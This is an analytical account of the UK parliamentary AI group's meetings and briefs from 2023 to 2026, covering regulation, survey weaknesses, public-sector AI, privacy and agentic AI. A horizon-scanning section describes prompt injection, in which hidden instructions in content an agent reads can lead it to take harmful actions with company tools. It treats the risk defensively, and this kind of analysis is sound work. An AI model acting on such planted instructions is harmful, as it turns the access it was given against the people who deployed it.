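At the group's meeting in June 2023, Antony Walker of the trade association techUK broadly supported the White Paper. He agreed with dividing the work among many regulators, because people would use AI in many different ways. He wanted ministers to separate immediate problems, such as deepfakes, from long-term and possibly hypothetical ones, and to start paying regulators for the extra work. But he thought the White Paper was "behind the debate already" on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

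Sulabh Soral, Deloitte's chief AI officer, was the most supportive of the plan. He argued that AI is a tool whose risks depend on its use, so a system that deals with customers needs different treatment from one that helps chemists find a stronger material. He feared that strict regulation would favour big companies, which are best at bending rules to their own advantage. But he also said that Deloitte's own regulatory specialists doubted the plan would work in practice, because regulators have different duties and targets and would not coordinate without a legal obligation. Farrer's summary of Soral's evidence leaves out this criticism.

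David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute objected that the White Paper treated the five principles alike. Regulators can enforce fairness through the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, and can draw on many safety laws, but transparency, accountability and redress have no such basis in law. Leslie therefore wanted legislation to address those gaps, and pointed to a bill on public bodies' use of algorithms that the group's co-chair, Lord Clement-Jones, had introduced in the Lords. He also complained that the government treated technology giants and small businesses the same way. He proposed making the producers of large models legally responsible for the models' outputs, and regulating dominant AI companies more like public utilities.

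Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, judged the plan on coverage, capability and speed. She thought its coverage was poor because parts of the economy have no regulator of their own. If an employer used a faulty AI system to sift job applicants, a rejected candidate would have to rely on equality and data protection law, which she thought was weakly enforced. Capability was also a problem because some regulators could not make a company open its system to a technical audit. The government expected to take at least a year to set up the first version, which she considered too slow.

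Roger Taylor of Accenture, formerly chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was the bluntest witness. He agreed with the principles and did not want hasty legislation, but predicted that the plan would fail. He said companies need to know whether they are acting legally, and could not work this out from the principles. He also warned that regulators would carry out their new duties badly without enough money. Responsible companies would then hold back while careless ones went ahead, making the policy "worse than useless".

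Farrer's six recommendations in Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) reflect this panel's views better than the 2022 recommendations reflect their panel's. Walker, Taylor and Bennett all asked for properly funded regulators, and nobody objected. His most consequential phrase, that the government should turn the principles into "practical guidelines and enforceable laws", had less support. Everyone could accept the guidelines, but the laws were mainly Leslie's idea, supported by Bennett's examples of gaps.

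The Institute of Directors went further in written evidence. It wanted legislation and a dedicated AI regulator, because a "patchwork" of existing bodies would confuse businesses trying to comply. Farrer printed this evidence in full but did not recommend a new regulator.

### What the survey can support

The members' survey before the meeting shows a preference for regulation, but a slight one. Big Innovation Centre does not give the number of respondents. The smallest number that fits all the printed percentages is 28, which would give these results:

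| Question | Result | If 28 people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Best strategy for the UK | 57% "responsible AI" regulation; 43% minimal regulation | 16 to 12 |
| Will the White Paper's "weak regulation" make the UK more competitive? | 50% agreed; 50% disagreed | 14 to 14 |
| Highest priority for the White Paper | 57% public trust; 21% easier innovation; 21% ethics | 16, 6 and 6 |
| Does the White Paper strike the right balance? | 54% agreed; 46% disagreed | 15 to 13 |

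If the sample was 28, two people changing their answers would have tied the first question, and one would have tied the last. A larger sample, such as 56, would also fit the percentages. It is also unclear who answered. Farrer refers both to "members of the APPG AI" and to its "Community", and Pavilion is open to people outside Parliament, so the figures are not reliable evidence of what MPs and peers thought.

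The wording of both questions was also a problem. The second described the White Paper's approach as "weak regulation", so the statement people had to judge already contained a criticism. Someone who thought the approach light but effective had no good answer. The first offered only two choices, both of which began with driving "growth and prosperity", and neither mentioned a new law or regulator.

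Respondents also ranked the five principles. Safety came first most often, followed by transparency, while fairness and redress ranked lowest. Redress is one of the principles that Leslie said had no basis in law, so the survey gives little support to the panel's strongest evidence for legislation.

### The minister's answer

The government published its response to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024. On 26 February, Saqib Bhatti, the minister for technology and the digital economy, discussed it with the group. The secretariat calls its record of the meeting, APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), a "creative transcript", so the quotations may not be word for word. The table compares what Bhatti told the meeting with the previous year's recommendations.

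| Recommendation in 2023 | Government position in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fit the rules to the context and the risk | Yes, as the White Paper already proposed |
| Turn the principles into guidelines and enforceable laws | Regulators to publish plans by the end of April; no new law yet |
| Regulate systems such as ChatGPT robustly | Voluntary testing of the most capable systems; binding measures eventually |
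| Lead on international alignment | 28 countries and the EU had signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit |
| Fund regulators adequately | £10 million to improve their skills and capacity |
| Involve academia, civil society and industry | Targeted consultations and meetings |

The government had already chosen the first of these and had announced the summit before the group's 2023 meeting. The funding for regulators is the clearest match, although techUK, the Ada Lovelace Institute and many others had been asking ministers for it directly. Yatin Mahandru of the technology company Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could ever keep pace with companies that could outspend them.

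Clement-Jones asked how the government could rely on a voluntary system in which regulators announced their intentions but had no real power to enforce them. Bhatti rejected immediate legislation, saying that binding measures would come eventually but "that time is not now", because acting too early could derail innovation. When Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked what a binding regime might look like, Bhatti gave no details, but he warned that the government would "not stand idly by" if developers stopped cooperating voluntarily. Leslie repeated his argument that transparency and accountability needed stricter requirements than the other principles, and Bhatti replied that he could not put one principle ahead of another.

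Zoe Webster, BT's AI director and a member of the group's advisory board, also wanted compulsory rules. She called for the commitments AI developers had made at Bletchley to become mandatory "sooner rather than later", along with a duty to report incidents. She said that suppliers trying to sell AI to BT struggled to answer basic questions about their own systems, and that smaller customers would find it even harder to get answers.

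The Conservatives lost the general election that July. The new Labour government said in its first King's Speech that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

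## Late 2024 to 2026: skills, public services, privacy and agentic AI

After the 2024 election, the APPG AI's briefs dealt more with how Britain could use AI than with how to restrain it. Birgitte Andersen of Big Innovation Centre wrote most of them. The fullest, the horizon scanning brief of February 2026, recommends that Britain lead in deploying agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out actions rather than only answer prompts. Much of the advice came after the government had announced something similar, and the recommendations omitted several of the witnesses' most specific proposals.

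### The talent shortage

In October 2024 the group met to discuss the shortage of AI workers. The most specific proposals in APPG AI's *Navigating the Global AI Talent Shortage* (2024) came from Yatin Mahandru of Cognizant, which helped to fund the group that year. He wanted the Apprenticeship Levy, a tax on large employers that pays for apprenticeships, to be more flexible so that companies could spend more of it on AI training. He also suggested a "global visa" for technology specialists. Andersen recommended both. Mahandru said a large company could pass only 25% of its levy money to smaller ones, and Andersen repeated this in an explanatory note, but the government had raised the limit to 50% that April. Labour's election manifesto had already promised a more flexible levy.

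Michael Mainelli, the Lord Mayor of the City of London, wanted employers and governments to rely on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Andersen recommended this too, but she also called for a precise legal definition separating generative AI from older machine learning. Mainelli had told the meeting that such a definition was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write, and perhaps not worth having. He complained that the EU's AI law was so broad that it could cover a computer calculating an average.

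Baroness McGregor-Smith, an APPG member who chaired the government's apprenticeships institute, said British employers had cut their investment in training by a quarter since 2005, which makes them partly responsible for the shortage.

### AI in government and welfare

On 13 January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. A week later the group met to discuss AI in public services.

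Cosmina Dorobantu of the Alan Turing Institute made the most specific proposal. She warned officials against trying to automate a whole process, such as issuing a passport, because such projects tended to be poorly designed and to provoke a public backlash. She proposed that they divide the process into "micro-transactions", such as checking a photo, and automate the suitable ones. Her team had counted about one billion micro-transactions a year in central government, and judged that AI could readily take over 120 million of them. APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025) keeps this distinction in the summary after her evidence, but not in the action points at the front, where Andersen tells the government to automate "passport applications and benefit eligibility checks". This sounds much like the approach Dorobantu had warned against.

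Rachel Astall of Beam, a social enterprise that supplies AI software to councils, asked the government to endorse a "test and learn" model and to publish the results of its pilots. Ministers had announced such an approach to public services the month before, so publishing the results was the more useful request, and Andersen kept it. Astall's own figures show why publication matters. Citing evaluations by councils and a University of Warwick team, she said Beam's note-taking tool saved each front-line worker more than eight hours a week. She estimated that 100,000 users would save the taxpayer over £40 million a week, which values each hour at about £50.

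Astall and Jon Atkin, whose company Favom was one of the group's funders, wanted public bodies to buy more from small firms. Atkin said that a sister company ran a purchasing scheme to do this. Andersen made procurement reform one of her ten action points. Favom stood to gain from such reform, but Beam, which was not a funder, asked for much the same thing.

Hugh Eaton, a colonel advising the Ministry of Defence, admired Clifford's plan but doubted that the government could carry it out. He said ministers had accepted all 50 recommendations and given 44 of them to the science department, one of the smallest in Whitehall. He wanted a stronger centre of government, much as the group had in 2017 when it proposed a minister in the Cabinet Office. A year later ministers said they had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments, according to a statement on the UK Parliament website. By that count Eaton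 was too pessimistic, although the government was assessing its own progress.

### Privacy professionals and the Information Commissioner

In March 2025 the group held a joint meeting with the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The IAPP's chief executive, Trevor Hughes, said that more than half of organisations had given responsibility for AI risk to whoever ran data protection, and that hardly anyone was expert in all the fields involved. Lara Liss of GE HealthCare made the most specific proposal, which was to codify the role of "AI governance professional", with set training, certificates and ethical guidelines. In its brief, APPG AI called recognised professional certificates "essential". The IAPP already offers one in AI governance, so it had an interest in the group's conclusion.

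Simon McDougall, a former deputy information commissioner who now works for the data broker ZoomInfo, gave a reason to think companies would hire such people without a new law. Their corporate customers already ask how they handle data, and he called ZoomInfo's response "cold, hard capitalism". The discussion also touched on whether Britain should make AI governance a legal duty and who would enforce it in healthcare, but Andersen recorded no answer.

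The June 2025 breakfast on privacy produced no list of recommendations. Its most specific proposal, a statutory code of practice for organisations deploying AI, was already a regulator's policy. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, promised the code in his office's strategy on AI and biometrics, which he launched at the event. Amit Kumar of Santander wanted regulation tailored to particular uses, with each bank deciding how accurate its models had to be.

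Jonny Hoyle, a social worker at North Yorkshire Council, described asking for his own care records. He wanted to know only a couple of things, but received boxes of badly redacted paper. He thought AI could help people in his position understand their histories. He also warned that software mapping the adults around a child might wrongly mark one of them as a risk.

In his speech, Edwards talked about stopping employers from misusing biometrics to monitor their staff. According to APPG AI's published record, Andersen instead emphasised in her closing remarks that privacy would help "to unlock the potential of our biometric data". This is close to her 2017 argument for sharing data by default.

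The group also published *AI, Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025) and *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). Speakers at the defence meeting in September 2025 included a Polish government minister, two British officers and a professor of military ethics.

### The horizon scanning brief

The meeting of 26 January 2026 was about what AI would be able to do next and how Britain should prepare. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) has seven findings:

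1. AI is moving from language models to agentic systems that can act in the real world.
2. Data is the central strategic asset.
3. Industry already uses agents, which raises questions about safety and responsibility.
4. AI needs better hardware and more energy, and computing with light may help.
5. Regulation should cover applications of AI, not the underlying technology.
6. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is a longer-term concern.
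7. AI will change jobs, so people will need new skills.

The first finding combines two different predictions. Yann LeCun, who had just left Meta to start AMI Labs, said that language models are "not appropriate for the real world". He expected a new kind of system to replace them, one that would understand video and sensor data as flexibly as today's models handle text. AMI Labs is trying to build such a system, so he had a stake in the prediction. Bob De Caux of the business software company IFS described agents that companies already use, and said these typically run on a language model.

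De Caux gave the clearest account of how agents work. An agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and acts on them. Some companies now use several together, with one proposing steps, another checking them against the rules and a third carrying them out. The main new security risk is prompt injection, in which something the agent reads contains hidden instructions. This is more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's tools than in a chatbot, because the agent may take a harmful action rather than just give a bad answer. De Caux thought an agent that lacks information should ask a person or recommend an action without carrying it out.

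Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning and medicine at Cambridge, wanted the NHS to become the world's leading testbed for medical agents. Most medical AI flags a risk and leaves the rest to the doctor. Her proposed system for patients with several long-term illnesses would use a "digital twin", a simulation of the patient and the surrounding services, to estimate whether acting early would prevent a hospital admission. She argued that such agents make governance easier because they can simulate a decision before acting and keep a record of their reasoning. This benefit depends on how closely the simulation resembles the patient. De Caux identified another weakness, that people may trust an agent too much when it hands them a decision.

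Viv Kendon, a quantum physicist at the University of Strathclyde, was the most cautious speaker. She compared quantum computing today with ordinary computing in the 1980s and saw "scant evidence" that it gives AI applications a real advantage. She did not expect quantum computers to handle large volumes of data even in ten years. She had more hope for photonics, which uses light to compute and might need less energy.

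Mark Taylor, a lawyer at Osborne Clarke, spoke about synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records. A developer can use it to train a self-driving car on crashes without waiting for real ones. If the data relates to no identifiable person, it also falls outside data protection law. But AI trained on the output of other AI can produce results that no longer reflect the real world. Taylor also said the law was unclear on whether synthetic data made from copyrighted work infringes copyright.

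### Where the five priorities came from

Andersen followed the findings with five "immediate priorities" for Britain. The table compares them with the speakers' printed evidence.

| Priority | What speakers proposed | What Andersen seems to have added |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in deploying agentic AI | Van der Schaar: use the NHS as a testbed | Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision |
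| Treat data as infrastructure | LeCun: train shared models on data that stays in each country; Kendon: fund data storage; Taylor: clearer copyright rules | National data systems for energy and transport |
| Build sovereign computing capacity | Kendon: fund photonics and quantum science | Domestic supply chains |
| Oversee autonomous systems continuously | Van der Schaar: keep checking medical AI after approval; De Caux: audit trails and clear responsibility | Little |
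| Invest in skills | Kendon: train scientists; De Caux: train supervisors and protect entry-level routes | Technical expertise inside regulators |

Some of the additions may come from discussion that the brief leaves out. The omission of open models from all five priorities is more striking. LeCun's main proposal was that governments outside the United States and China should jointly support open AI platforms, which anyone could adapt, so that a few companies would not control what people read and hear. Andersen's call for domestic supply chains responds to the same worry differently, leaning towards national self-reliance.

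De Caux had asked for every high-impact agent to have an "operator of record" and for companies to report incidents. Andersen kept De Caux's general aims of accountability and auditability but dropped both measures, although a department could have written either into a regulation. IFS, which has a seat on the group's advisory board, sells software that uses agents and so would benefit from the first priority, but De Caux's own recommendations were mostly about safeguards.

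### Should regulation cover only applications?

Andersen reported "broad agreement" that regulation should focus on how people use AI. In the printed evidence, only LeCun takes this position, in a summary of his answers to questions. He argued that rules on research would slow innovation, damage open-source projects and concentrate power, because large companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation and small ones often cannot. Mainelli's 2024 evidence adds a practical reason to regulate use, since a law on a technology has to define the technology.

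The opposing case, for regulating models themselves, is that one general-purpose model can have thousands of uses, and a flaw such as vulnerability to prompt injection can affect all of them. If rules covered only applications, a hospital might have to answer for a weakness in a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. David Leslie's 2023 proposal on the liability of model producers is consistent with this argument. Laws can also cover both models and applications. The EU's AI Act regulates risky uses and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

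The British government's November 2026 plan for a facial recognition law fits LeCun's principle because it regulates a particular use. But Parliament also worried in 2026 about access to the most advanced foreign systems, a problem that rules on applications do not address.

### Is AGI a longer-term concern?

The finding on AGI has even less support in the printed evidence. Andersen wrote that "most speakers" considered AGI and superintelligence longer-term concerns, but none of the five statements mentions either. The meeting's programme listed a discussion of how to align and safely deploy increasingly general systems, so the topic may have come up in the part of the meeting that the brief leaves out. LeCun's statement does not fit the finding well, since he expected systems with a general understanding of the physical world "over the next few years".

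There is a practical case for Andersen's judgement, because ministers have limited time and can already identify and act on problems such as unreliable agents and biased data. It is also hard to know what a law on AGI should require, given LeCun's warning against assuming that future AI will be a more powerful version of today's.

The counterargument is that laws and institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until AGI is close will probably be late. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, have both warned that people could lose control of AI more capable than themselves. The group could have heard this argument from its own advisory board, which includes the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, according to APPG AI's 2026–27 programme. AI also improved so quickly during 2026, especially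 in mathematics and software, that calling AGI "longer-term" now looks like a poor reason to postpone the subject.

### The other meetings of 2026

None of the six later evidence meetings planned for 2026 seems to have produced a public brief. The meetings were to cover AI Growth Zones in March, technology sovereignty in May, young people's views in June, global leadership in September, autonomous vehicles in October and welfare in November. In May the horizon scanning brief was still at the top of Big Innovation Centre's *Publications* page, followed by a brief on mental health. Other briefs may be on Pavilion, where Big Innovation Centre offers "premium access to insights" to the group's associates.

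The meeting on sovereignty did take place. An associate of the group described it in *Time for the UK to engage with Europe on AI sovereignty*, on the Liberal Democrat website Lib Dem Voice, and concluded that Britain depends too heavily on foreign AI infrastructure and language models, particularly American ones. The article is one supporter's account of a meeting chaired by a Liberal Democrat peer, so it is a poor substitute for a brief. It also mistakenly calls the group the "House of Lords APPG".

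### Before or after government policy?

The group was late to take up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. The Action Plan had proposed them in January 2025. That November, the UK Government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* explained how ministers would reduce planning barriers and attract investment. The minister Narayan (2026), in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan*, announced the newest zone three days after the horizon scanning meeting. In its programme for March 2026, the group was still asking what the "strategic purpose" of the zones was.

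A brief could still have been useful then, because the results remain uncertain. In May, Lloyd (2026, *AI Growth Zones*) told the House of Lords that the five zones had attracted over £28 billion in private investment commitments. Narayan (2026, *AI Growth Zones*) expected them to create more than 15,000 jobs. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes that such figures are mainly commitments and forecasts, and gives a mixed assessment of the early results.

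Most of the horizon scanning priorities also came after government policy on the same subjects. The Action Plan had already proposed a National Data Library and more public computing power, and by January 2026 the government had switched on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and promised a sixfold expansion at Cambridge. Ministers had proposed their own regulatory sandboxes, under the name AI Growth Lab, in October 2025. The advice on overseeing AI agents was ahead of policy, since Britain still seems to have no general rules for them.

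Sovereignty is a less clear case. The government pledged in its 2025 industrial strategy to build sovereign capabilities and has since set up an AI sovereignty fund, but Pinsent Masons reports that it refused, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities it wanted. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a clearer strategy in 2026 and warned that Britain might lose access even to its allies' technology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*. Andersen's priority is similarly vague, since she wanted domestic capacity in "critical AI supply chains" but did not specify which ones were critical.

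Parliament, regulators and the press seem to have made few references to these briefs, and the Lib Dem Voice article is about a meeting. Regulators do work with the group on events. The Information Commissioner's Office helped organise the 2025 breakfast, and the 2026 programme included another breakfast with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators coordinate their work.
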